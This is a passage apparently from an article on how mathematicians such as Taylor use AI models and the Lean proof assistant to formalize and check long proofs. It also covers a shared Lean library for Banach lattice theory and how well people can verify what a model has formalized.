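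Taylor lets AI write nearly everything when the goal is to check quickly whether a theorem is correct, but guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model when exploring the overall structure of a proof or a field. Long papers benefit most. A paper of over 100 pages on partial differential equations typically divides into five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. If Lean has confirmed one part, the authors can treat it as a checkpoint and take bigger risks with the next.

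People are still responsible for definitions in this way of working. Another colleague, David Muñoz-Lahoz, maintains a shared Lean library for their field, Banach lattice theory, and had its core theory in place within two months. Authors who use it don't each have to define the same objects, and readers don't have to check new definitions for every paper. Taylor still thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the person has to look for the best way to state and prove it.

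Taylor found that ten hours of teaching was enough to check confidently that a model had formalized the papers correctly. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did much worse with short postconditions, but they were judging unfamiliar functions, whereas Taylor had written the theorems and knew what each one was supposed to state. A referee from another field would first have to learn the definitions.
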